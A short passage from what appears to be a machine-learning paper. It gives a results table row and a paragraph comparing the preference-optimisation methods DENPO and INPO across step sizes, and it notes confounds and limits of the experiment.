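| Eight times | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 58.3 ± 1.0% |

With each method at its best setting, DENPO beats INPO by 4.6 percentage points. DENPO has no advantage at the default step size, and its large lead at the other end of the step-size range comes mostly from INPO performing worse than the starting model. DENPO contains both a stabilising term and an exploration step, so the stabilising term could account for much of the difference. The training feedback also came from a scalar reward model, so the experiment does not test the general preferences for which the proofs require data on deviations.
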